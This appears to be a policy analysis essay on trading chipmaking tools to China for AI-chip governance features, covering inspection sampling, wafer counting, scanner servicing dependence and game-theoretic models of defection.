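Another of Aarne and Petrie's ideas would require less policing inside SMIC. Each accelerator could contain two security processors, one from China and one from a rival bloc, and would lock down if their outputs did not match. A Chinese fab that had copied the keys of its own processor could not forge a statement by itself. They suggest that the duplication might raise the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, and they think a deal would still be possible at that level. Both sides would still have to trust the casing and the circuit that compares the two processors, and inspectors would have to confirm that every accelerator had both.

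### Sampling finished chips

Inspectors could pick finished chips at random for thorough testing. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one in a thousand. The laboratory would feed each chip unusual inputs to see whether it misbehaves, try to open it to see whether it disables itself, and image some of the sample in enough detail to compare the circuits with the approved design.

Suppose a fab slips n altered chips into its output and inspectors sample each chip with probability p. One altered chip avoids selection with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

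chance of sampling at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/1000 and n = 1000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote calls the formula the probability that none is sampled, but that is a slip, and they interpret the 63% correctly.)

| Altered chips | One in 1,000 sampled | One in 100 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
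| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The testing workload seems manageable. Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies is enough for 800,000 accelerators, so inspectors would test 800 a year at a 0.1% sampling rate and 8,000 at 1%.

Whether a 63% chance of detection is good enough depends on how the altered chips would be used. Secretly training a model with 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 32,000 Ascend 910Cs running at half their rated speed. Inspectors who sampled one in a thousand would expect to pick 32 of them, so the chance of missing them all is negligible. A thousand altered chips would need about eight years to do the same work. But sampling is a poor defence against misuse that needs only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that even a few could be enough to run a model in forbidden ways, and one might be enough to steal a powerful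 model that the security hardware was protecting.

The formula also holds only if the test detects every altered chip in the sample. If the alteration shows up only in detailed imaging, and the laboratory images a tenth of its sample, the effective sampling rate falls to one in 10,000. The chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips then drops from 63% to about 10%.

Most importantly, inspectors can only sample the chips that the fab gives them. If SMIC secretly made accelerators without the features and shipped them separately, those chips would never enter the sample. Inspectors could partly address this by testing chips obtained elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions independent teardowns, in which a laboratory takes apart a finished chip. Teardowns of Huawei servers from ordinary customers would reveal chips without the features on the open market,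 but not those in a military data centre.

### Could the machines count the wafers?

To catch hidden production, inspectors need an independent estimate of how many wafers the fab processed. Scanners could provide one, because they keep records of the wafers they expose, which engineers use to diagnose faults. The proposals for verifying AI agreements don't seem to cover this use of the records, or whether visiting service engineers could do the counting.

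This reverses the earlier output calculation. Suppose the logs of ten scanners show 1,375,000 exposures in a month. At 100 exposures per wafer, the fab processed 13,750 wafers. If it had declared only 10,000, inspectors would ask the fab to account for the other 3,750.

The wafer estimate depends heavily on the number of exposures per wafer, which the fab knows far better than the inspectors. SMIC might say it needs 110 because it often has to strip a badly printed layer and print it again. The same logs would then fit 12,500 wafers. The difference of 1,250 wafers would yield about 40,000 good dies, enough for 20,000 accelerators a month. Inspectors could narrow the range by following a few batches through the whole line and counting the exposures.

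A fab could also alter the logs, so inspectors would want other counts to compare them with. A DUV scanner's light source fires a countable number of laser pulses, and its parts wear out after a certain number of them. If a fab needed new laser parts far sooner than its declared output implied, inspectors could ask it to explain the difference. Packaging plants may be an even better place to count, because every accelerator needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. MIRI's draft treaty notes that this memory makes AI chips easy to tell apart from phone chips, so unexplained memory stacks would point to undeclared AI chips more clearly than unexplained exposures would.

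Service engineers already go into fabs and understand the machines, so they could read the counters at little extra cost. But if they acted as inspectors, SMIC would have good reason to keep them away from its most sensitive lines and to hire Chinese repair firms where it could. Many of the engineers also live in China and could get into trouble with the authorities for sending production data to a foreign government. It would be safer for the engineers to maintain a sealed counter and for a separate inspector, with an agreed right of access, to read it.

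### What China would object to

Beijing does not appear to have said what it thinks of foreign inspectors in its fabs, so its objections are partly guesswork, but secrecy would surely be one. An inspector who can check a wafer count can also learn SMIC's yield, its process steps, its customers and which Chinese tools it relies on. American officials could use this to write better export controls, so China could be worse off for cooperating. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so Beijing would have to authorise the reporting.

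Sovereignty would be another problem. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets one authority disable their chips remotely. Requiring a foreign signature before SMIC could load a new mask would be more intrusive, since it could delay every chip on the line, including those for Chinese phones. Beijing would probably accept a counter on the scanner much more readily than a lock.

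The inspections would also be one-sided. Under the 1987 treaty, Soviet inspectors watched an American plant while American inspectors watched a Soviet one. China would open its fabs in return for equipment and would learn nothing about Intel's or TSMC's. China might demand matching features on American accelerators, or at least inspectors from neutral countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful compromise on secrecy. It lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during a visit, as long as the state makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

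### What the checks would miss

Even a well-run system would leave three large gaps.

Some future fabs may use only Chinese tools, so foreign suppliers would have no record of their machines and could not affect them by withholding parts. If the 20 or so scanners that Aishengna plans to make in 2027 were accurate enough for 7 nm chips and half as fast as an NXT:1980i, they could support about a million 910Cs a year at the CTS rate. Satellites could spot a new fab under construction but could not show which chips it made. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of their size and complexity, and suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as such fabs become easier to build. Tracking would have to include Chinese-made tools, which only Beijing could arrange.

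The tools that China has already imported are a bigger problem in the near term. The Ascend programme needs only a fraction of the imported scanners, so if a deal covered only ten new machines, Huawei could still make all its accelerators on the old ones. ASML's delivery and service records would give inspectors a good starting list of scanners, but etching and deposition tools are far more numerous and harder to trace. The sellers would have to require China to register its old machines as a condition of buying new ones, and China would then be accepting foreign inspection of equipment it already owns.

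The last gap is the chips that already exist. According to figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, China has about 1.12 million AI chips that nobody has traced to a particular company, Koopmanschap and Barten report. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by a recall to add the features to some of the chips. They admit that governments could press companies to falsify the records. Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about the recall. They think it would take one to two years to develop a sealed box that fits around existing hardware and contains a separate security processor, and about another year to make and install the boxes. Inspectors would still have to find the chips first, and by then there would be more chips to find. At Huawei's 2026 target, China would make another 1.2 to 3.2 million accelerators without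 the features in the time CNAS expects the features to take to develop.

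## Which kinds of access can be withdrawn later?

If inspectors found that Huawei was leaving out the governance features, the sellers could refuse to supply anything more, but they could not take back a scanner already in a Shanghai fab. A cut-off would hurt SMIC only to the extent that its machines still needed something from abroad. The table ranks the parts of the offer by how much a cut-off would take back, from most to least.

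| Item | What China would lose | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts that only one or two foreign firms make | Every future replacement | When stocks run out, in months or a few years |
| Software support | Help with diagnosing faults, and later versions | At the first fault that needs it |
| On-site engineers | Quick repairs and the maker's expertise | Within days, but many of the engineers would stay in China |
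| System upgrades | Future improvements, but not those already installed | Gradually, as other countries' fabs pull ahead |
| A delivered scanner | Nothing at first | Over years, as parts wear out |
| A delivered etching or deposition tool | Nothing at first | Perhaps never, if Chinese firms can supply the parts |

This order is a judgement, because nobody appears to have published data on immersion scanners that lost their maker's support. Parts rank above engineers because an engineer in Shanghai can change employer in a week, while a replacement laser or lens needs a supplier.

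### How a scanner fails without its maker

The US government has pressed the Netherlands since at least April 2024 to stop ASML from servicing chipmaking tools in China (Lim 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). ASML's staff were still working there in mid-2026. ChinaTalk describes engineers stationed full time at the fabs, who do preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and replace worn parts.

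If ASML's engineers left, the scanners would keep working at first. But if a machine stopped with a fault that the fab's own staff could not diagnose, a repair that used to take hours might take weeks. The scanners would also lose accuracy, though more slowly. The wafer stage, which carries the wafer under the lens, has to return to the same position within a few nanometres, and heat, vibration and wear gradually throw it off. Fabs can correct small errors themselves with test wafers, but a full realignment may need ASML's procedures and software.

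Then parts would run out. The laser, for example, wears predictably. An immersion scanner's laser fires about 6,000 pulses a second from a gas-filled chamber, which wears out after tens of billions of pulses. If a chamber lasts for 40 billion pulses, and the scanner runs 500 hours a month with the laser firing half the time, it uses 5.4 billion pulses a month and the chamber lasts a little over seven months.

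The whole Ascend programme might need 30 scanners, on the generous estimate. If SMIC had no spare chambers when supplies were cut off, and the installed ones were evenly spread in age, about four scanners would stop each month and all 30 would be idle within eight months. But a stockpile of only 50 chambers would keep them running for an extra year.

China could also take part-used chambers from its 300 or so other immersion scanners. If those chambers had half their lives left on average, they could keep 30 scanners running for about three years. Beijing would be very unlikely to shut down most of its car-chip and memory production for this, but chambers from a tenth of the other machines would still add nearly four months. A cut-off could therefore disrupt production of ordinary chips well before it affected Huawei's, so it would be a poorly targeted punishment for breaking a promise about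 AI chips.

Etching and deposition tools also wear out parts, since plasma eats away at the inside of an etching chamber. But ChinaTalk judges Chinese versions of these tools to be good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, though they are slower and too few to replace every foreign machine quickly. A fab that could not repair a Tokyo Electron etcher might eventually replace it with a Chinese one, but it has no Chinese replacement yet for a scanner at 7 nm.

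### Would yields fall within 12 to 18 months?

IO+, a Dutch technology news site, wrote in November 2026 that yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance. It gave no source or method for the figure, which does not seem to come from an engineering study. The article is also unreliable on another figure, a warning it attributes to ASML's finance chief that a servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15%. AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* credits that estimate to Bank of America and says it covers a ban on both selling and servicing immersion scanners.

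Other forecasts are similar and no better supported. ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who think all the tools would be inoperable within a year. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC's best scanners might become inoperable by 2025. The warning followed a report, also relayed by van Gerven (2024) in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences for maintaining those scanners expire at the end of 2024. SMIC was still making Ascend chips in December 2026, but this doesn't refute the forecast because ASML was apparently still servicing machines in China.

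A better test is the licence that American toolmakers have needed since October 2022 to service advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC has kept making 7 nm chips. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports that Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said at a Semafor event in November 2026 that if ASML left, someone else would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to other makers' tools, and that the fabs using them still ran normally.

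Fouquet has an interest in saying so because he wants to keep the business. His comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because Chinese firms have much more experience with etching tools than with scanners. Still, after four years without American servicing, Chinese fabs seem unlikely to simply stop. SMIC's 7 nm yields could plausibly fall within 12 to 18 months if it has few spare parts, but the public evidence does not establish this.

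### Who would do the repairs?

ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their Chinese field engineers locally, according to ChinaTalk, and toolmakers often use subcontractors. If the companies left, fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. The specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for some difficult jobs would be harder to replace.

Some fabs already do more than routine repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that SMIC and other state-backed chipmakers have fitted ASML scanners with new wafer stages, sensors, optical parts and control systems. Some of the parts came from scanners dismantled abroad and others from grey-market suppliers. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed them.

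Supplies of parts are harder to judge. ChinaTalk names RSLaser, a Beijing company, as a possible source of replacement lasers, but it is uncertain how well these would work in ASML's machines. It is also unclear whether a servicing ban would stop Cymer and its Japanese rival Gigaphoton from selling lasers directly to Chinese fabs. TrendForce expects fabs to stock up on parts and turn to outside repair firms, but thinks those firms may struggle with precision components, proprietary software and process settings. No public count of China's spare parts seems to exist. IO+ says, without giving a source, that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough scanners for three years of expansion. Any scanners not yet installed could also be used for parts.

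Shanghai Aishengna might also take over the machines, as @lithos_graphein predicted in the Hindustan Times, and earn money repairing them while learning how they wear out. Sellers would have to consider that before carrying out a threat to end servicing, and Beijing would know they had to.

### Running is easier than running well

A scanner can keep printing wafers for years while losing the speed and accuracy that make it useful for AI chips. Suppose that without ASML's help, SMIC's scanners run for 400 hours a month instead of 500, and poorer alignment adds 0.05 fatal defects per square centimetre to the 0.14 that a 40% yield implies. The yield of a 6.65 cm² Ascend die then falls to e^(−6.65 × 0.19), or about 28%, so each wafer gives 23 good dies instead of 32. This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that defects are spread randomly across a wafer, and those from misalignment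 are not really random. With the lost hours included, output falls by more than 40%.

A car chip of half a square centimetre would lose only about 2.5% of its yield from the same extra defects. Its output would fall by 22%, almost entirely because of the lost hours. Chips at 28 nm also tolerate larger alignment errors, so the actual yield loss would probably be smaller.

SMIC would presumably respond by keeping its most accurate scanners for the finest layers of Ascend dies and moving worn ones to coarser work. This would only delay the effect on AI chips, because the accurate machines would wear too. The grey-market upgrades could restore some accuracy, and Tom's Hardware points out that even small improvements in alignment add up across dozens of layers.

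Those upgrades also make it harder to offer servicing without improving the machines. Tom's Hardware notes that regulators find it technically and legally difficult to tell a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade. If an engineer replaces a worn stage with a newer, steadier model, the scanner may end up better than it was when SMIC bought it.

### Can ASML switch scanners off remotely?

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable some of its machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg cited unnamed people, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment. The shut-off applies to ASML's EUV machines, according to the version of the story in Taipei Times (2024). TSMC is the biggest customer for those machines, and China has none. The South China Morning Post version adds that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this ability and that the Dutch government had run simulations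 of an invasion.

There is no comparable report about immersion scanners. According to TNW (2024), the shut-off for EUV machines would reportedly work through the software updates they need during maintenance. TNW also quotes ASML as saying that its software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems, and speculates that the code might well contain a kill switch. Software that controls a machine could in principle stop it, but that does not show that ASML has built a kill switch into the NXT:1980i, or that ASML could use one on a scanner that a Chinese fab kept disconnected from outside networks.

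ASML could perhaps add an expiring software licence to scanners sold under a deal, which would let the sellers withdraw use of a machine after delivery. Beijing would be hard to persuade, since it summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a far less important product. Chinese engineers would also have years with the scanner to try to find and remove the lock. Fabs in other countries might worry that their own machines could be disabled too.

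### What happened to Samsung and SK Hynix

The US government has already withdrawn and replaced permission to bring chipmaking tools into China, though the permission was held by two friendly companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes flash memory in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. All these plants rely heavily on American etching tools.

- In October 2022 the new American controls came with one-year exemptions for the two companies.
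- In 2023 the Commerce Department made their plants "validated end users", which let them import certain controlled American tools without individual licences and with no end date.
- In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran American export controls, told them he wanted to cancel this status. Zafar, in *US Considers Canceling Chinese Factory Chip Equipment Waivers*, reports that part of the aim was to match China's rare-earth licences, which reportedly expired after six months. A White House official said there was no plan to do it yet.
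- In August 2025 the department announced the cancellation, with effect from 31 December. It said it would license tools to keep the existing plants going, but not to expand or upgrade them.
- At the end of December 2025 it gave both companies an annual licence to bring in tools during 2026.

The latest dispute concerns Dalian. In November, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reported that Washington was withholding approval for American tools that SK Hynix needed there. This put pressure on the company's plan to build flash memory fabs in New York, just before a year-end deadline for American tax incentives. Under the plan, its American subsidiary, Solidigm, would build two fabs in Marcy, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026).

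Washington never removed a machine from a Korean-owned plant. It could only limit later deliveries, and the companies kept producing with the machines they had. But The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*, a Reuters report from August 2026, says that Samsung and SK Hynix feared future limits on repairing and servicing their existing tools. According to its sources, both began testing etching tools from the Chinese company AMEC about two years earlier, as a backup. Samsung denied testing them for its China factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

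Washington can press Samsung and SK Hynix much harder than SMIC, because their biggest fabs are in South Korea and use tools from the same American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers as their Chinese fabs. If they secretly hired unauthorised engineers in Dalian, or passed a scanner to a Chinese chipmaker, they would risk supplies to the rest of their business. Both also have investments in the United States, and their government is an American ally. SMIC has no large business abroad to protect, Washington has already blacklisted it, and its main owners are Chinese state bodies that want it to stop depending on foreign tools.

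However, South Korea also has leverage over the United States. SK Hynix can delay $45 billion of investment in New York, and Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, considers the country indispensable to American plans. The MATCH Act's exemption for foreign-owned plants probably reflects the same dependence. The Korean case is therefore weak evidence about whether SMIC would keep its side of a deal to get a licence renewed.

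### Leases, small stocks and short licences

Nobody appears to have proposed leasing chipmaking tools to China. ASML would still own a scanner it leased to SMIC, but its ownership would matter little if Beijing refused to let the scanner leave. When Western sanctions ended the leases on more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft in 2022, Moscow let Russian airlines re-register the planes and keep them. The airlines flew many of them for years with parts from third countries or from other planes.

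ASML would also have to finance the machines itself. Ten scanners would tie up about $730 million, which it could lose if the deal collapsed. It could demand the full price as a deposit, but a lease with a full deposit is much like a sale with a right to a refund. With a smaller deposit, ASML or its insurers would bear the risk of a dispute between governments.

Limiting stocks of parts is more promising, because the sellers would only have to withhold the next shipment. The limit would need to be tight. On the earlier assumptions, 300 scanners use about 490 laser chambers a year. If fabs overstated their needs by 10%, they could put aside 49 chambers, enough to run 30 Ascend scanners for a year after a cut-off. Exchanging new chambers only for old ones would prevent much of this stockpiling, as long as the suppliers checked that the old ones were worn out.

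Fabs would dislike having so little in reserve, since a late delivery could stop a production line worth billions of dollars. Toolmakers would dislike it too, because a customer that cannot count on the next delivery has a strong reason to buy a Chinese machine instead. Servicing, parts and upgrades brought ASML €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its sales, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

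Annual licences create the same problem over a longer period. Uncertainty over American permission gave AMEC a chance to have its machines tested in Korean-owned fabs. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Reuters that Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30% less than comparable foreign ones. Applied Materials has a lot to lose if such trials succeed, since its sales in China were $8.53 billion in its 2025 financial year, 30% of its total.

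Governments can also stop supplies without waiting for a licence to expire. The Straits Times' *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments* describes letters the Commerce Department sent in April 2026 telling toolmakers to halt certain deliveries to two Hua Hong facilities. Reuters noted that Hua Hong might be able to replace the tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who welcomed the order, said it would have no effect unless it also covered shipments from the American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

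Scanner servicing has fewer substitutes, and the Dutch licences that were due to expire in 2024 are a precedent for permitting it for a limited time. Limits can also be partial. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reports that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company could service a small number of restricted machines in China as long as it used no American content. A deal could instead permit American parts for each year that China met its conditions.

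ASML would still object. IO+ warns that obeying an American servicing ban could expose the company to legal claims under China's blocking rules, which Beijing wrote to counter foreign sanctions. Fouquet's complaint about losing "control" also matters for verification, because ASML's engineers know how the machines are running. If they leave, the sellers lose much of their information about the scanners when they most want to know what SMIC is making with them.

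## Would China be better placed if it took the tools and then broke the deal?

China would be better off breaking the deal if it could keep the tools running well without foreign help. It could be better off complying every year if its scanners would lose 40% of their output without ASML, but probably not if they would lose only 10%. Chinese firms seem likely to learn to maintain ASML's scanners some years before they can build equally good ones, and a breach during those years would do the sellers the most damage.

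### The commitment problem

Two sides face a commitment problem when a bargain would benefit both, but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it once the bargain has made that side stronger. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* uses this idea to help explain why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone, even though each knows exactly what the other wants. Meeting repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

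If China broke the deal, the sellers would still be around to refuse the next delivery, so repeated dealing could work as long as they had something else China needed.

Fearon's article also covers a state that expects to grow stronger. Its rival may attack early, doubting that the rising state will honour today's terms later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift has to be. If both states care a lot about the future, bargaining breaks down when

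Δ × (1 − d) > d

Δ is how much one state's chance of winning a war rises from one period to the next, and d is the fraction of the disputed territory's value that a war would destroy.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year and both states discount the future by 5% a year, so holding all of it forever is worth 20. War would destroy a fifth of that. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 to it. Next year its chance will drop to 40%. The rising state could then get 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 by fighting and would not settle for less, which leaves at most 10.4 for its rival. At best, then, peace gives the declining state the whole territory this year and a share worth 10.4 next year. Together these are worth about 10.9 today, less than the 11.2 it can expect from fighting now.

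If the same shift took three years, the declining state could hold the whole territory for those three years and then take its 10.4. That is worth about 11.8 today, which is more than it would expect from war. The rising state would accept the wait because its later share is worth more to it than fighting now.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies disputes over things that make their owner stronger, as territory often does. Fearon finds that the states never fight if a small gain in territory always brings only a small gain in military strength, even though one concession leads to another. One state keeps demanding a slice just small enough that the other would rather give it up than go to war.

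In his simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the slice it can take each year is c × (1 − δ)², where c is the cost of war to the other state and δ is how much the states value next year compared with this one. If a war would cost as much as four years of the whole territory is worth, and δ is 0.95, the slice is 1% a year. Starting from an even split, the state making the concessions would disappear in about 50 years, even though conceding was the sensible choice every time.

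The result depends on how much strength each piece of territory adds. If it adds little, the concessions get smaller and the two states settle near an even division. If it adds a lot, the larger state ends up with nearly everything.

A small concession, such as a river crossing or mountain pass, can make war possible again if it suddenly makes the state that receives it much stronger. Fearon found that any jump in strength could be enough if the states were patient. Powell showed that this result depends on treating war as a one-off loss, which hardly matters to a very patient state. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction d of the value at stake, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain, or 25 percentage points when d is a fifth.

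### Would tool sales shift power suddenly?

Neither author was writing about chipmaking tools, and the comparison is loose. In it, the sellers correspond to the state giving up territory, refusing to sell corresponds to war, and power means China's ability to make AI chips without anyone's permission.

Refusing to sell would destroy much less value than war, so an agreement would avoid a smaller loss. If the sellers lost 2% of what was at stake by refusing, instead of 20%, Powell's condition would require a shift of only about two percentage points. But refusal also settles less, because war in these models decides the dispute permanently, whereas Chinese toolmakers would keep improving even if ASML sold them nothing to study.

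Selling China immersion scanners would probably improve its chipmaking only gradually. Ten more would add about 3% to the number it has that can do 7 nm work, and yield and memory seem to limit Huawei more than scanners do. EUV scanners would certainly cause a jump, and an etching or deposition tool might too, if it went to an SMIC production line that was short of that machine.

Delivering the tools in stages would keep each step small, but small steps can add up, as in Fearon's 50 years of small slices. After the first ten scanners, China could ask for ten more in return for keeping the features in its chips. The sellers might agree each time, because losing the features would seem worse than supplying ten more scanners, and they could end up supplying a hundred.

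The more serious shift would come from Chinese engineers learning to do ASML's work. Powell found that the same condition applies whether a shift is caused by the bargain itself or by something outside it, such as economic growth. The sellers can schedule their deliveries, but they can't control when a Beijing laser company produces a working replacement.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength to reassure its rival, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or limit their missiles. In his model, states that can bargain over the sources of power as well as territory never fight, however fast power would otherwise shift.

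For the tool trade, that could mean China giving up one old scanner for each new one. Its fabs would have more accurate machines, but the same number of them. This would shrink the offer, though, and Chadefaux's basic model fits scanners badly because in it the sources of power, like cannons, have no other use. A scanner also makes chips for cars and washing machines, so giving one up means losing that output too. Chadefaux adds that negotiations over power can fail because of third parties or domestic politics, and this trade involves the Dutch, the Japanese and Congress.

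### China's choice each year

A simple sum covers most of what Beijing would weigh:

net gain from complying = (output of serviced tools − output of unserviced tools) + value of new deliveries − cost of the features

All the terms are in one unit, where 100 is a year's output from properly serviced tools. The disadvantage of the features for China is mostly political, including whatever Beijing thinks it gives up when foreigners can see where its chips are or limit what they do.

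The numbers that follow are illustrative, though the 60 for unserviced tools roughly matches the earlier rough estimate that SMIC's Ascend output would fall by more than 40% without ASML's help.

- If unserviced tools produce 60, the sum is (100 − 60) + 10 − 30 = 20, and China complies.
- If local servicing lifts 60 to 90, it is (100 − 90) + 10 − 30 = −10, and China breaks the deal.

The sum reaches zero when unserviced output is 80. Above that, China would be better off with its own repairs and no features.

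Tools already delivered give China a reason to comply only to the extent that they need foreign servicing. Suppose a new batch of scanners adds 10 units to yearly output when serviced. If the scanners would produce 6 without servicing, they add 4 to the yearly gain from complying. If they would produce 9, they add 1, and if they need no foreign help, they add nothing. But the scanners also increase the number of chips that must carry the features. If the burden of the features rises with output, say by 3 for this batch, the delivery strengthens the deal slightly while China depends heavily on ASML's servicing (4 − 3 = 1) and weakens it once China needs little of that servicing (1 − 3 = −2).

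China's engineers would presumably improve over time, so in the next table unserviced output rises by 10 a year. In the last column, the features also take three years to develop, which is within CNAS's range. Development costs China only 5 a year, and the full cost of 30 begins when Huawei has to put the features into everything it makes.

| Year | Output without foreign servicing | Net gain if the features cost 30 from the start | Net gain if they cost 5 until year 4 |
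|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 35 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 90 | −10 | −10 |

In the last column, China complies for three years, collecting servicing and new tools, then stops just as the first chips with the features are due. It does not need to cheat before then, so inspectors would find nothing wrong. The sellers would get some designs and test chips. Holding back most deliveries until the features are in production would reduce what China collected, but it would also give China less reason to enter the deal.

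This calculation leaves out anything China would lose elsewhere. If a breach also cost it 15 a year in tariffs or lost access to other goods, complying would still be worthwhile in year 4 (−10 + 15 = 5). The threat of those losses might deter a breach for longer than the threat of ending servicing, if Beijing believed Washington would follow through. China would also lose more if the sellers stopped servicing every Chinese fab, including those making car chips, but ASML would then lose far more business, and the Dutch government might refuse to go along.

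### What the sellers would lose

The sellers' main loss is the capacity China keeps after a breach, minus the domestic tools it would otherwise have built.

Suppose China receives ten scanners and breaks the deal straight away. Everything the scanners make is extra until Chinese firms can supply equivalent machines, after which China could have had the capacity anyway. The table shows the total extra output in scanner-years (one scanner working for a year at full output) and the number of Ascend 910Cs this could support at the cautious CTS rate of 100,000 per scanner per year.

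| Output without foreign servicing | Chinese scanners arrive in two years | Chinese scanners arrive in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 scanner-years (1.2 million) | 30 scanner-years (3 million) |
| 90% | 18 scanner-years (1.8 million) | 45 scanner-years (4.5 million) |

The arrival date matters more than the quality of repairs. In the five-year case, ten scanners could support about four to six times the 800,000 accelerators that Huawei's 2026 target allows for. These are upper estimates for the next few years, because they assume memory and packaging keep up, but they could be too low in the long run. If China still couldn't make enough scanners in the 2030s, imported ones would keep adding to the total, and ten that lasted ten years at 60% would provide 60 scanner-years.

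Imports might also take orders from Chinese toolmakers. If the earlier guess about speed is right, ten ASML scanners could replace everything Aishengna plans to make in 2027. If the fabs cancelled their orders with Aishengna, a breach would leave China worse off than if it had never made the deal, with ten imported scanners doing the work of six instead of domestic machines doing the work of ten. But Beijing could foresee this, and its rule on buying Chinese equipment suggests that it would make sure Aishengna still had customers.

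Servicing compares well with new scanners on this measure. Suppose the MATCH Act had ended servicing, and China's roughly 300 most capable scanners had lost 22% of their output, the earlier estimate for car chips. Restoring servicing would then give China about 66 scanner-years of output a year, while ten new machines would give it at most ten. After a breach, China would keep only the spare parts it had stockpiled and the benefit of recent maintenance.

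China would gain most, and the sellers would lose most, if China broke the deal when it could maintain ASML's scanners but not yet build its own. That period could well last several years, because fitting replacement stages and sensors to an existing scanner, as some Chinese fabs reportedly do, is much easier than designing a new one.

### A model of defection in AI agreements

In an appendix to their report on chip features, Aarne and Petrie consider the related question of whether two rival powers would keep a broad agreement limiting dangerous AI development. Each power can comply or secretly break the agreement to get ahead. Once the other side detects a breach, both abandon the limits and race.

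Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth U(W), while losing it is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe that harms both. P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the side which broke the agreement first goes on to win. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

They suggest that winning might be worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. The risk figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They double that estimate because the survey allowed for international coordination and they want the risk without it. A state would then break the agreement only if it expected to win with a probability above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. They think quick detection would make such confidence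 unlikely. But the threshold is sensitive to how much states want to win, and would drop to 56% if winning were worth 2.

The model doesn't include tool transfers. The closest point is a remark that the lagging state could offer concessions to the leading state if it had no interest in joining. But in the tool trade, the United States and its allies are ahead, and they offer the concessions to China.

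Adding tools to the model would change two of its terms. Suppose regular deliveries raise the agreement's value to China from 1 to 1.1, which raises the threshold from 74% to about 81%. Suppose also that the extra chips raise China's chance of winning after a breach from 70% to 75%. China keeps the agreement while the deliveries last, because 75% is below 81%. When they end, the threshold returns to 74%, and China would do better to break the agreement. These figures are invented, and China's real chance of winning a race is probably much lower because it has so much less computing power. But they show how a deal could hold while the sellers kept shipping and fail soon after.

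The model suits a general AI treaty better than this trade. Leaving location checks out of some Huawei accelerators would be a serious breach, but it would not set off an all-out race by itself. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that real violations vary in severity, and that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. A deal over tools would need some response of that kind, since ending all servicing over one batch of non-compliant chips would give up most of the sellers' leverage over China.

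### Use the leverage or keep it?

Egan and Nie of CNAS would keep the tools out of China because the machines outlast the chips they make. The five-year case in the table supports them, since ten scanners could help produce millions of accelerators after the deal collapsed. They also report that allies have begun to see American export controls as negotiable, because the White House seems open to business with China while Congress proposes tighter rules. Offering scanners in a trade would confirm that impression, and a Dutch minister might then wonder why ASML should give up sales to uphold a control that Washington was willing to trade away.

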